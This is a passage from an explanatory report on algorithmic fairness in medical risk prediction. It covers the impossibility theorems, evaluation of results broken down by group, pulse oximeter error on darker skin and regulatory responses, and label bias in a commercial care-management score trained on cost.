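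*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) discusses this effect under its name in economics, infra-marginality. The "margin" is the threshold. To check whether a system holds two groups to the same standard, one has to look at patients close to the threshold. Error rates also count patients far from it, so they change with the mix of patients even when the standard stays the same.

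For example, a clinic might start checking another 800 people at 5% risk in the 20% group. That group's false positive rate would fall from 41% to 21% and its false negative rate would rise from 12.5% to 27%, even though nobody's advice would have changed.

A group's higher error rate also does not prove that the system has worse information about that group. Using the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending whose AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Black defendants still had a much higher false positive rate. Making the model worse for them could have closed the gap, but only by lowering its AUC for them to 0.57, barely better than chance.

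Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually apply one threshold to the most accurate risk estimates available. This is treatment parity with risk as the similarity metric, and it depends entirely on the quality of the estimates. Calibrated estimates can still be poor. If the system gave everyone in the 10% group a score of 10%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the system would flag none of the 40 patients in that group whose risk is really 50%.

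Error rates can also differ between groups because the same feature predicts illness differently in each, as HbA1c does in men with and without G6PD deficiency. In such cases, the gap in error rates does show a fault in the scores.

### Reading results broken down by group

An evaluator who sees only a table of error rates cannot tell these two causes apart. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which gaps to expect from the best possible model, trained on unlimited data that represent the patients properly. The answer depends on how the groups differ. For a group-blind model, their main cases are these (the examples are only illustrations):

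| How the groups differ | Example | Is the model calibrated in each group? | Are error rates equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have different mixes of records, but a given record carries the same risk | One group is older | Yes | Not in general |
| The illness is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | An infection has spread further in one district | Not in general | Yes |
| They have the same mix of records, but a given record carries different risks | One group has had a harmful exposure that nobody recorded | Not in general | Not in general |
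| The illness is equally common, but looks different | A rash is harder to see on dark skin | Not in general | Not in general |

Treatment parity and equal error rates can coexist even when base rates differ, as in the infection case. Suppose a swab detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in every district. A positive result is then correct 82% of the time where 20% of people are infected, but 67% of the time where 10% are, so a doctor needs to know the patient's district to get the correct probability of infection. In all four cases, giving the best possible model the patient's group makes it calibrated within groups but does not guarantee equal error rates.

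Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second comparison alongside the usual one. The evaluator reweights the whole set of patients so that its mix of records matches that of one group, then compares the result with the group's actual result. In the example with three kinds of record, all 2,000 patients reweighted to match the 10% group would have a false negative rate of 40%, the same as that group's actual rate. The mix of records therefore explains the entire gap. If a difference remained, patients with the same record would have different risks in different groups, and the evaluator should look for the reason.

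The researchers tested this on two prediction tasks using US census survey data. Differences in the recorded features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted who had a high income than when they predicted who had public health insurance. For insurance, the features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

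The method cannot show that a model works well. A group-blind model may fit one group badly because the training data included few people like them, and still pass if people with the same record have the same risk in both groups. Suppose the system in the example had learned too little about patients at 25% risk and never flagged them. There would still be no unexplained gap after reweighting, even though the system would miss far more ill people than necessary.

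A model that looks calibrated in a hospital's records may be wrong about the wider population if those records are unrepresentative. For example, the hospital may have test results only for patients whom doctors chose to test, and that choice may have depended on both how ill the patients were and which group they belonged to. The evaluator then has to make explicit assumptions about how doctors chose. Pfohl and colleagues leave for future work how to separate errors due to limited data from those that even the best model would make.

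A developer who reports accuracy by group should therefore give the four counts, the base rate, the confidence intervals and the distribution of risk scores for each group, because a single error rate per group doesn't show why the rates differ.

### Ways round the theorems, and their price

Pleiss and colleagues asked whether a score could stay calibrated in both groups if only one kind of error had to be equal between them. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they measured errors by average scores. Their method withholds information from the better-served group by replacing the scores of some of its patients, chosen at random, with the group's base rate. This keeps the score calibrated but makes it less informative. The method replaces enough scores to make the chosen error equal in both groups.

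In the example with three kinds of record, ill patients have an average score of 35% in the 20% group and 22% in the 10% group. To equalise the averages, the system would have to give a score of 20% to about 87% of the patients in the 20% group, whatever their records showed. This would not benefit patients in the 10% group, and two patients in the 20% group with the same true risk of 50% might be given scores of 50% and 20% purely by chance.

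Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can keep calibration and equalise the chosen error with fewer mistakes, if the original models are as good as they can be. They tried the method on three datasets. It added few mistakes only when predicting heart conditions in 906 adults, where the weighted errors for middle-aged and older people were already nearly equal. It was impossible for COMPAS, because white defendants would have needed scores worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. The researchers suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

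*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) describes a way to combine calibration with equal error rates. The scores must be calibrated, but error rates must be equal only for the flags produced by applying one threshold to those scores, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not rule this out. It is possible if the system can flag patients with equal error rates across groups and, in each group, the share of flagged patients who are ill is at least the threshold and the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below it.

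The example meets these conditions at a threshold of 20%. The least harmful solution has a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in both groups. In the 20% group, the system flags only the patients at 50% risk. Everyone else scores 12.5%, the average risk of the patients at 5% and 25%. In the 10% group, it flags the patients at 50% risk, about 119 of the 160 at 25%, and three at 5%. The simplest calibrated scores for this group are 31% for flagged patients and 6% for the rest.

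The scores are calibrated and the error rates match, but a patient at 25% risk never gets a flag in the 20% group and has about a three-in-four chance of one in the 10% group. Positive predictive value also differs, at 50% in one group and 31% in the other. If a missed illness counts as four false alarms, both groups are worse off than under the single threshold on accurate scores. Total harm rises from 425 to 500 in the 20% group and from 300 to about 313 in the 10% group.

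The full method searches for the most accurate scores that meet both requirements, but it still needs some randomisation. Reich and Vijaykumar tested it on non-medical data, where it removed the racial gap in COMPAS error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tested a version on loans that equalised only the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approved. The most accurate model approved 80% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66% of those with less, while the adjusted model approved 73% of each group. A model without the sensitive features approved 60% and 52%, so leaving out information lowered approval rates for both groups.

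A designer who cares most about how far patients can trust the advice might instead equalise predictive values. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for doing this using scores calibrated within groups. If the scores are wrong by at most two percentage points, the gap in positive predictive value between groups is at most four points.

Many designers will settle for measures that are nearly equal. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that a small margin of error allows many models to have similar false negative rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds, based on earlier experiments, that this tends to become easier as models improve. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain both findings. The total departure from calibration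 and equal average scores must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between a patient's score and the true outcome (1 if ill, 0 if healthy). In the example with three kinds of record, that minimum is 0.10 × 0.26, or 2.6 percentage points. It shrinks if the base rates are closer or the scores are more accurate.

Near-equality on these measures can still conflict with treatment parity. The system in the earlier example had a false negative rate of 30% and a PPV of 50% in both groups. Suppose the designer raises the threshold for the 20% group alone, and 48 patients there lose their flags, 12 of whom are ill. That group now has a false negative rate of 36%, a false positive rate of 13% and a PPV of 55%, compared with 30%, 7.8% and 50% in the other group. No gap is larger than six points, whereas the false positive rates used to differ by nearly ten. But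 the 48 patients had an average risk of 25%, and patients in the other group with the same risk may still be flagged. Whether a six-point gap is small enough is also a medical judgement, since here it means the system misses 12 more ill patients.

### What the theorems do not show

The theorems prove that some measure must be unequal when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but they do not justify any particular gap, because a badly built system can be worse for one group on every measure. They also do not rule out equal accuracy when base rates are the same. A developer who attributes a gap to the theorems should show that the base rates differ and that better data would not narrow it. For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues thought the most useful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants by collecting more data or better features. Unlike withholding information,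 this would reduce the gap by helping the people the system served worse.

The theorems also do not show which measure to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, and philosophers disagree about the answer. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mostly reveal conflicts between flawed definitions of fairness, and set no deep limit on how fair an algorithm can be. Their view is persuasive for error rates when the risk estimates are sound, as the example with three kinds of record illustrates, but it is much less reassuring when nobody has checked the estimates.

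Finally, both proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova worried that this could distort the COMPAS results, because the police never identify many offenders and may catch more of them in one group than in another. Medical records have a similar problem. Because doctors tend to diagnose diabetes late in men with G6PD deficiency, the records show some ill men as healthy. If a system correctly flags one of them, an evaluator who relies on the records will count a false positive. The recorded base rate will also be too low, and every comparison that uses it will be wrong.

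## Pulse oximeters and errors in the input data

A system that applies the same sensible threshold to everyone can still serve a group badly if one of its inputs is wrong more often for that group. HbA1c is one such input, and pulse oximeter readings are another. A pulse oximeter clips onto the finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A blood sample from an artery gives an accurate value, but only for one moment, and taking it is often painful. Doctors therefore seldom take one, and for most patients a doctor or an AI system has only the clip's reading. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, cite a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had the arterial test.

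### How the device turns light into a reading

The clip shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 900 to 940) into the finger. Haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin that carries it. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through changes slightly with the pulse. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, describe the calculation:

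R = (ΔT_red / T_red) ÷ (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared)

reading = C1 − C2 × R

T is the average amount of light that gets through, and ΔT is the change during a pulse. The manufacturer finds the constants C1 and C2 by testing the device on volunteers and comparing R with the oxygen saturation measured in their arterial blood. A higher R means lower saturation.

Dividing by the average light would cancel out anything that does not pulse, including skin, if each light had a single wavelength. But the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in ordinary oximeters produce a band of wavelengths. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly than the longer ones. The red light that reaches the blood through dark skin therefore has a longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. As a result, the pulse changes the red light less, R falls, and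 the reading is too high. The error grows as oxygen falls, because it comes mainly from haemoglobin without oxygen.

In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect of skin pigment with nail polish that absorbs light much as melanin does. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a glass slide painted with the polish in the path of the light. The polish shifted the centre of the red band by about 7 nanometres, and the LED oximeter read too high, especially at low saturations. Putcha and colleagues used Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and light patches of skin. The red light signal changed less with oxygen levels under the dark patches.

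About 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, according to Benner and colleagues. Calibrating mostly on dark skin would only reverse the problem, since light-skinned patients would then get falsely low readings and more false alarms.

### Small shifts and missed patients

Researchers had reported the error for decades, but it drew wide attention only when Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in 2020. They compared nearly 50,000 pairs of oximeter readings and arterial measurements from hospital patients. Occult hypoxaemia, dangerously low blood oxygen hidden by a reassuring reading, occurred in 11.4% of the pairs for Black patients and 3.4% for white patients. Later studies mostly found a smaller gap. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled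 15 studies of 207,464 hospital patients and found that occult hypoxaemia was 1.67 times as common among Black patients as among white patients. The ratio was 2.31 when pairs of readings were counted instead of patients.

All of those studies relied on recorded race, but the EXAKT study, reported in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), measured skin tone itself. The researchers recruited 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units and deliberately included many people with darker skin. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. Staff took a reading from up to two of the devices just before drawing arterial blood, which produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. They also measured the colour of the back of each patient's hand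 with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records how much light of each wavelength a surface reflects.

At the same true saturation, all five devices gave higher readings on darker skin. The average difference between a typical patient with dark skin and one with light skin was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the device. Even a difference this small can matter, because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Martin and colleagues measured how often each device read above 94% when a patient's true saturation was 92% or lower. Across the devices, this false negative rate ranged from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. Depending on the device, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on dark skin as on light skin.

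The choice of device mattered as much as skin tone. The lowest miss rate on dark skin (7.6%) was much lower than the highest on light skin (26.9%). But devices that missed few patients generally did so by reading low for everyone, which produced more false alarms.

False alarms were also less common on darker skin. All five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward shift on dark skin sometimes brought the reading closer to the true value. Anyone who compared only false alarm rates would have concluded that the devices worked better for dark-skinned patients.

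The usual standard for oximeters hides all this. It uses a single figure called ARMS (accuracy root mean square), which combines bias, the average error, with spread, the standard deviation of the errors:

ARMS = √(bias² + spread²)

Suppose a device reads on average half a point too low on light skin and half a point too high on dark skin, with a standard deviation of two points on both. ARMS is 2.06 for each group, so the device meets accuracy parity on that measure. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, then among patients with a true saturation of 92%, 11% of those with light skin and 23% of those with dark skin will get a reading above 94%. In EXAKT, too, ARMS showed no clear pattern by skin tone, even though the false negative rates differed widely.

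The gap may be a different size at home. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the effect of skin tone worse. Martin and colleagues also did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

### One reading, two risks

Suppose an AI system reassures everyone with a reading of 94%. Benner and colleagues calculated how often the true saturation would be below 88%:

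chance of occult hypoxaemia = 1 − Φ((94 − 88 − bias) / spread)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The bias and spread figures come from the recent studies that Parr and colleagues pooled.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| Spread | 4.48 | 3.80 |
| Standard deviations between 88% and the expected true value | 1.08 | 1.46 |
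| Chance of occult hypoxaemia at a reading of 94% | 14% | 7% |

The system gives both patients the same advice on the same reading, but reassuring advice is wrong twice as often for the Black patient. As with HbA1c, whether this meets treatment parity depends on whether the similarity metric uses the reading or the true oxygen level in the blood.

The table also shows that bias is only part of the problem. If the bias for Black patients fell to 0.44 and the spread stayed at 4.48, their risk at a reading of 94% would still be about 11%, and roughly half the gap in risk would remain.

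These are modelled risks, and Benner and colleagues did not check them against individual patients with a reading of 94%. They also applied the same average error to every reading, although EXAKT shows that the error changes with saturation. In the model, occult hypoxaemia is 2.1 times as common in Black patients across all readings of 92% or more. That is close to the 2.31 that Parr and colleagues found by counting pairs of readings, so the overall size of the gap is plausible.

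### Why a different threshold for Black patients falls short

The obvious correction is to subtract a fixed amount from Black patients' readings or, equivalently, to raise their alarm threshold by that amount. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, tested this on 218,000 pairs of measurements from American intensive care units. They counted a true saturation below 88% as low and raised an alarm whenever the oximeter reading fell below a chosen threshold.

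| Patients | Threshold | Low oxygen detected | False alarms when oxygen was not low |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5 | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black | 88.5 | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black | 90.5 | 29.4% | 4.0% |

With the same threshold for everyone, the oximeter had a lower detection rate and a higher false alarm rate for Black patients than for white patients. Raising the threshold for Black patients by two points almost closed the gap in detection, but false alarms were then 60% more common than among white patients. Patwari and colleagues found no pair of thresholds that made both rates equal across the two groups.

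Bias alone would have been easy to remove. If every reading for one group is two points too high, subtracting two points corrects them all. Spread is harder to correct because some readings are far too high and others far too low, and nobody can tell which from the reading. It also makes the readings of patients with low oxygen overlap more with those of patients with normal oxygen. Shifting every reading by the same amount leaves that overlap unchanged, so the designer can miss fewer patients only by accepting more false alarms. In the American data, the reading was wrong by more than ten points in 8.1% of the pairs from Black patients and 4.9% of those from white patients.

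A comparison with Asian patients illustrates the difference. Their readings were also too high on average, but raising their threshold by one point gave nearly the same detection and false alarm rates as for white patients. (The data included about twenty times fewer Asian patients, so this result is tentative.)

The evidence for unequal spread is weaker than the evidence for unequal bias. In the recent studies that Parr and colleagues pooled, the confidence intervals for the spread overlap, at 3.10 to 6.49 for Black patients and 2.80 to 5.17 for white patients. Older studies put the spread at 1.68 and 1.55, which are nearly equal. EXAKT gives some support to Patwari and colleagues, because AUC tended to be lower on darker skin. AUC depends only on how the readings rank patients, so subtracting a constant from a group's readings can't change it.

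A higher threshold might still be worthwhile, even though it doesn't make the device equally accurate for both groups. Among Black patients, it would find about 74 more of every 1,000 with low oxygen and cause 12 more false alarms for every 1,000 without it. Many doctors would accept that if a false alarm leads only to an arterial blood test. Raising the threshold for everyone would also find more patients with low oxygen, without using race. Parr and colleagues mention a proposal to raise the target range for all patients from 92–96% to 94–98%, but this could lead doctors to give oxygen to people who don't need it.

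### Race is a poor measure of skin tone

A race-specific threshold is also flawed because melanin causes the error, and race only roughly indicates how much melanin a patient has. The American records listed only one race for each patient. Patwari and colleagues point out that the United States long classed anyone with any Black ancestry as Black, so the category includes people with very different skin tones. A light-skinned patient recorded as Black would get a correction for an error that the device barely makes, while a dark-skinned patient recorded as Asian might get too little correction.

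Mixing skin tones within a group may also explain part of the unequal spread. If the bias varies with melanin and a group contains a wide range of melanin levels, its errors will be more spread out even if the device is quite consistent for each person. Measuring skin tone would then remove some of the spread. Some would remain because dark skin lets less red light through, which makes the signal noisier.

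Correcting for measured skin tone is also easier to reconcile with treatment parity. Two patients with a reading of 94% and very different skin tones are no more alike than the two men with an HbA1c of 5.5%. But nobody has a correction that works in general. Martin and colleagues found that the error depended on the device and the true saturation as well as on skin tone, and concluded that their results could not support a single piece of clinical guidance. There is also no gold standard for measuring skin tone, and the result depends on which part of the body is measured. Pologe and colleagues note that even on one finger, dark-skinned people often have much darker skin behind the cuticle than beyond it, so a small change in the clip's position can change the reading.

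### Better light

A better solution is to remove the cause by using lights that each have a single wavelength. Melanin could then dim each light but not shift its wavelength, and the division in the formula would work as intended. Lasers come close to a single wavelength. The red laser in the device that Pologe and colleagues tested has a bandwidth of less than one nanometre.

Benner and colleagues estimated the benefit by drawing a straight line through the average errors for white and Black patients, plotted against typical melanin levels, and extending it to zero melanin. This gave a bias of −0.27 and a spread of 3.1. With those figures, occult hypoxaemia would fall by 83% among Black patients (from 5.4% to 0.9%) and by 65% among white patients (from 2.6% to 0.9%). White patients would benefit too because their skin also contains melanin. But a line through two points is a weak basis for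 such precise figures, and the melanin levels and oximeter errors came from different people.

Pologe and colleagues tested lasers on 18 healthy volunteers, nine with very dark skin and nine with very light skin, while lowering their oxygen levels in steps by giving them air with extra nitrogen.

| Device | Bias on dark skin | Bias on light skin |
|---|---|---|
| LED oximeter from Medtronic | 3.25 | 1.03 |
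| LED oximeter from Masimo | 3.07 | 2.27 |
| Prototype laser oximeter | 0.26 | −0.01 |

The laser nearly eliminated the difference in bias, and its readings on dark skin were also less spread out than those of either LED device. But the trial was very small, and four of its five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. The LED devices' readings were also no more spread out on dark skin than on light skin, so the trial can't show whether lasers would remove the unequal spread that Patwari and colleagues found. Manufacturers would also have to make sure a laser did not overheat the skin.

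### What the US regulator has proposed

The Food and Drug Administration's earlier guidance suggested that manufacturers include at least two dark-skinned people in a test, or 15% of the participants if that was more. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft issued in January of that year, recommends much larger tests. A manufacturer would recruit at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings at saturations from 70% to 100%. The device would have to meet three criteria:

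- ARMS is below 3% for all participants together.
- The difference in bias between any two skin-tone groups is below 1.5 points when the true saturation is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.
- The difference in bias stays below the same limits across a 100-point range of measured skin colour, which covers most of the distance from very light to very dark skin.

This is a clear improvement, but the limits are loose. Martin and colleagues observe that a difference of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found in EXAKT, where it was associated with large differences in missed patients. The draft also sets no limit on differences in spread between groups, but it recommends plots that would show them, and a buyer could ask the manufacturer for these plots.

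According to the latest reports, the FDA has not yet finalised the guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Manufacturers would not have to follow its recommendations even once it is final. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the FDA also wants makers of oximeters already on sale to test them for differences between groups, and plans to list the devices that pass.

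Buyers have to read manufacturers' claims with care. Philips reports an ARMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a new sensor (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). That is a good overall result, but ARMS alone can't show whether the sensor misses low oxygen levels more often in dark-skinned patients.

### What an AI system inherits

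An AI system that takes oximeter readings as input also takes in their errors. The best evidence of the consequences comes from simpler rules that use the readings in the same way. Parr and colleagues describe a study of patients with COVID-19 in American hospitals. Some had a hidden need for treatment, meaning that their true saturation was below 94% but their oximeter reading was above it. The odds of a hidden need were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Black patients with a hidden need also waited 2.1 to 4.5 hours longer for treatment than other patients. The study found no clear effect on deaths, and Parr and colleagues judged the evidence on harm to patients too limited for firm conclusions.

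Putcha and colleagues give further examples. A common protocol for deciding how urgently emergency patients need care requires an oximeter reading for everyone with breathing problems. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, accepts oximeter readings as proof that a patient needs oxygen at home. Researchers validated a risk score for blood clots in the lung with arterial measurements, but popular online calculators let doctors enter an oximeter reading instead, so many users give the score a less accurate input than the one it was tested with.

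None of these is a machine learning model. A model could do somewhat better, because other inputs, such as breathing rate, may indicate that a patient is short of oxygen. But more data of the same kind would not remove the error. Suppose a group-blind model predicts occult hypoxaemia from the reading alone, and 80% of its training patients are white and 20% Black. Using the risks that Benner and colleagues calculated, it would predict a risk of about 8% for a reading of 94%, which is slightly too high for white patients and far too low for Black patients, whose risk is 14%. Adding race would correct the average for each group, but the model still could not identify which Black patients with a reading of 94% had occult hypoxaemia.

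The error is even harder to notice if the developer also uses oximeter readings to decide who had low oxygen, because wrongly reassuring a patient whose reading is falsely high then counts as a correct answer. The model's measured accuracy could be the same for every group while it missed low oxygen far more often in dark-skinned patients.

### Checking any input

A designer can check any input the way these studies checked oximeters, by comparing it with the best available test in a sample of patients from each group. The sample should include patients whom doctors would not normally test. For example, Parr and colleagues found no studies of occult hypoxaemia outside hospitals, although many people use oximeters at home.

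The designer should calculate the bias and the spread for each group, concentrating on patients near the threshold where the advice changes. An average over all patients can hide errors there, as it did with ARMS. It is also worth counting directly how many patients in each group end up on the wrong side of the threshold. What to do next depends on the result:

| Result of the comparison | What the designer can do |
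|---|---|
| Bias and spread are similar in all groups | Use the input, and repeat the check if the device changes |
| Bias differs, but spread is similar | Correct the reading, preferably using the cause of the error instead of race |
| Spread differs | Find a better measurement, or send patients near the threshold for the more accurate test |
| The error differs between devices | Record which device took each reading, and check each model separately |

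These checks need fewer patients than a comparison of false negative rates, because every patient contributes, whether ill or not. If the pooled figures for oximeters are right and the errors are roughly normally distributed, about 520 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in bias, and about 290 would give the same chance of detecting the difference in spread. A hospital could collect data from that many patients, and so could a developer who plans to use a system on thousands.

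## Risk scores trained on the wrong outcome

Accurate inputs are of little use if a system is trained to predict the wrong outcome. A risk score is trained on past records that include an outcome for each patient, called the target or label. Records often lack the outcome that matters, so the developer chooses a stand-in. If the stand-in measures that outcome less accurately for one group than for another, the score has label bias. The best-known example is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

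### Equal scores, unequal illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a risk score using its inputs, predictions and target, which outside researchers rarely get to see. Health systems used the score to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

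The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared the scores with the number of chronic conditions each patient had in the following year. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher systolic blood pressure, by 5.7 mmHg, and higher HbA1c, by 0.6 percentage points.

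To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They swapped a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are the study's most quoted figures. They measure the size of the disparity, but a real score could not be expected to remove all of it, because the simulation used conditions that nobody could have known in advance.

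Black patients were more ill than white patients, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. They accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the score flagged them more often than white patients (about 4.5% against 2.8%). Comparing only these rates, without accounting for illness, might have wrongly suggested that the score favoured Black patients.

### How the score could pass both tests

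The score was group-blind in that it did not use race. It was based on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. The system treated patients with equal scores the same way.

Its target was each patient's total medical spending in the next year, and it predicted this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The researchers' test for bias was:

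E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

R is the score, Y is an outcome, and E is the average. The equation extends calibration within groups to any outcome. It roughly holds if Y is cost and fails if Y is the number of chronic conditions.

The two results differ because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

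Prices can add to the problem. *Payments to Physician Practices*, a study of 152,336 outpatient visits, found that practices received an average of $43 per standard unit of doctors' work for white patients and $39 for Black patients. Recorded costs can therefore differ between two patients who get the same care.

Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and a system predicts perfectly who will have high costs and offers extra care to exactly those people.

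| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| Seriously ill patients with high costs (offered care) | 80 | 50 |
| Other patients with high costs (offered care) | 20 | 5 |
| Share of correct predictions about cost | 100% | 100% |
| Share of seriously ill patients missed | 20% | 50% |
| Share of patients offered care who are seriously ill | 80% | 91% |

The system meets both standards when judged by cost, because it is always right and patients with the same future costs get the same advice. But it fails both when judged by illness, because it misses far more ill patients in Group B and can give two equally ill patients different advice because one has had less care. The base rate of serious illness is the same in both groups, so the theorems about unequal base rates do not justify the gap.

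Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, call this "performance-invariant bias" because the usual performance measures stay equal while the patients selected differ. The term is clumsy but useful, since descriptions of the case often obscure this. Gao and colleagues, for instance, describe the commercial score as less accurate for Black patients, which is true only if accuracy is measured against illness.

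### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. The models differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
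|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3% of risk scores. The model also became better at finding illness, as this group now had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions instead of 10.5%. It became worse at predicting total costs, which matters to a health system that wants to save money. But the top 3% still accounted for 18.2% of the costs that a care programme might prevent, compared with 18.7% before.

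In the earlier example with exact risk estimates, closing the gap in false negative rates required violating treatment parity. Here, a better target makes the advice given to equally ill patients more similar and narrows the accuracy gap between groups, without any rule based on race. A designer who finds that the two standards conflict should therefore check the target before accepting a trade-off. Even a perfect target may leave some gap in error rates if base rates differ.

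### The vendor and the scores that followed

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. When the researchers and the company tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes plans to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

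The company's public response was more guarded. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* names the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. State regulators told the company to stop using the score or produce evidence against the study. UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which was correct but did not answer the criticism.

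UnitedHealth also said that doctors' knowledge of their patients should guide the choice of who enters the programme, but doctors in the study corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping its enrolment rate for each band, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted conditions within each band.

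Optum was following common practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) checked a Medicaid model for racial bias by comparing its predicted costs with actual costs, which is essentially the same test that the 2019 score passed.

Some hospitals have switched from predicting cost to predicting hospital use. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) audited a score at UC Davis Health in California that predicts emergency visits and unplanned admissions over the next 12 months. Among 114,311 patients, Black and Hispanic patients had roughly 14% higher odds of admission than white patients with the same score, so the score underestimated their risk. Yet at the threshold for outreach, it flagged 51% of the Black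 patients who were later admitted and only 39% of the white ones. Someone comparing only false negative rates might have concluded that the score served Black patients better. But Black patients were admitted about twice as often, so a larger share of them had high scores, which hid the underestimate.

Whether hospital use is the right target depends on the purpose. UC Davis wanted to reduce unplanned admissions and emergency visits, which hospital use measures directly. But it is another proxy for illness. It misses ill people who stay at home, and it may overstate the illness of people who use an emergency department because they have no other source of care.

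### If cost is the only target available

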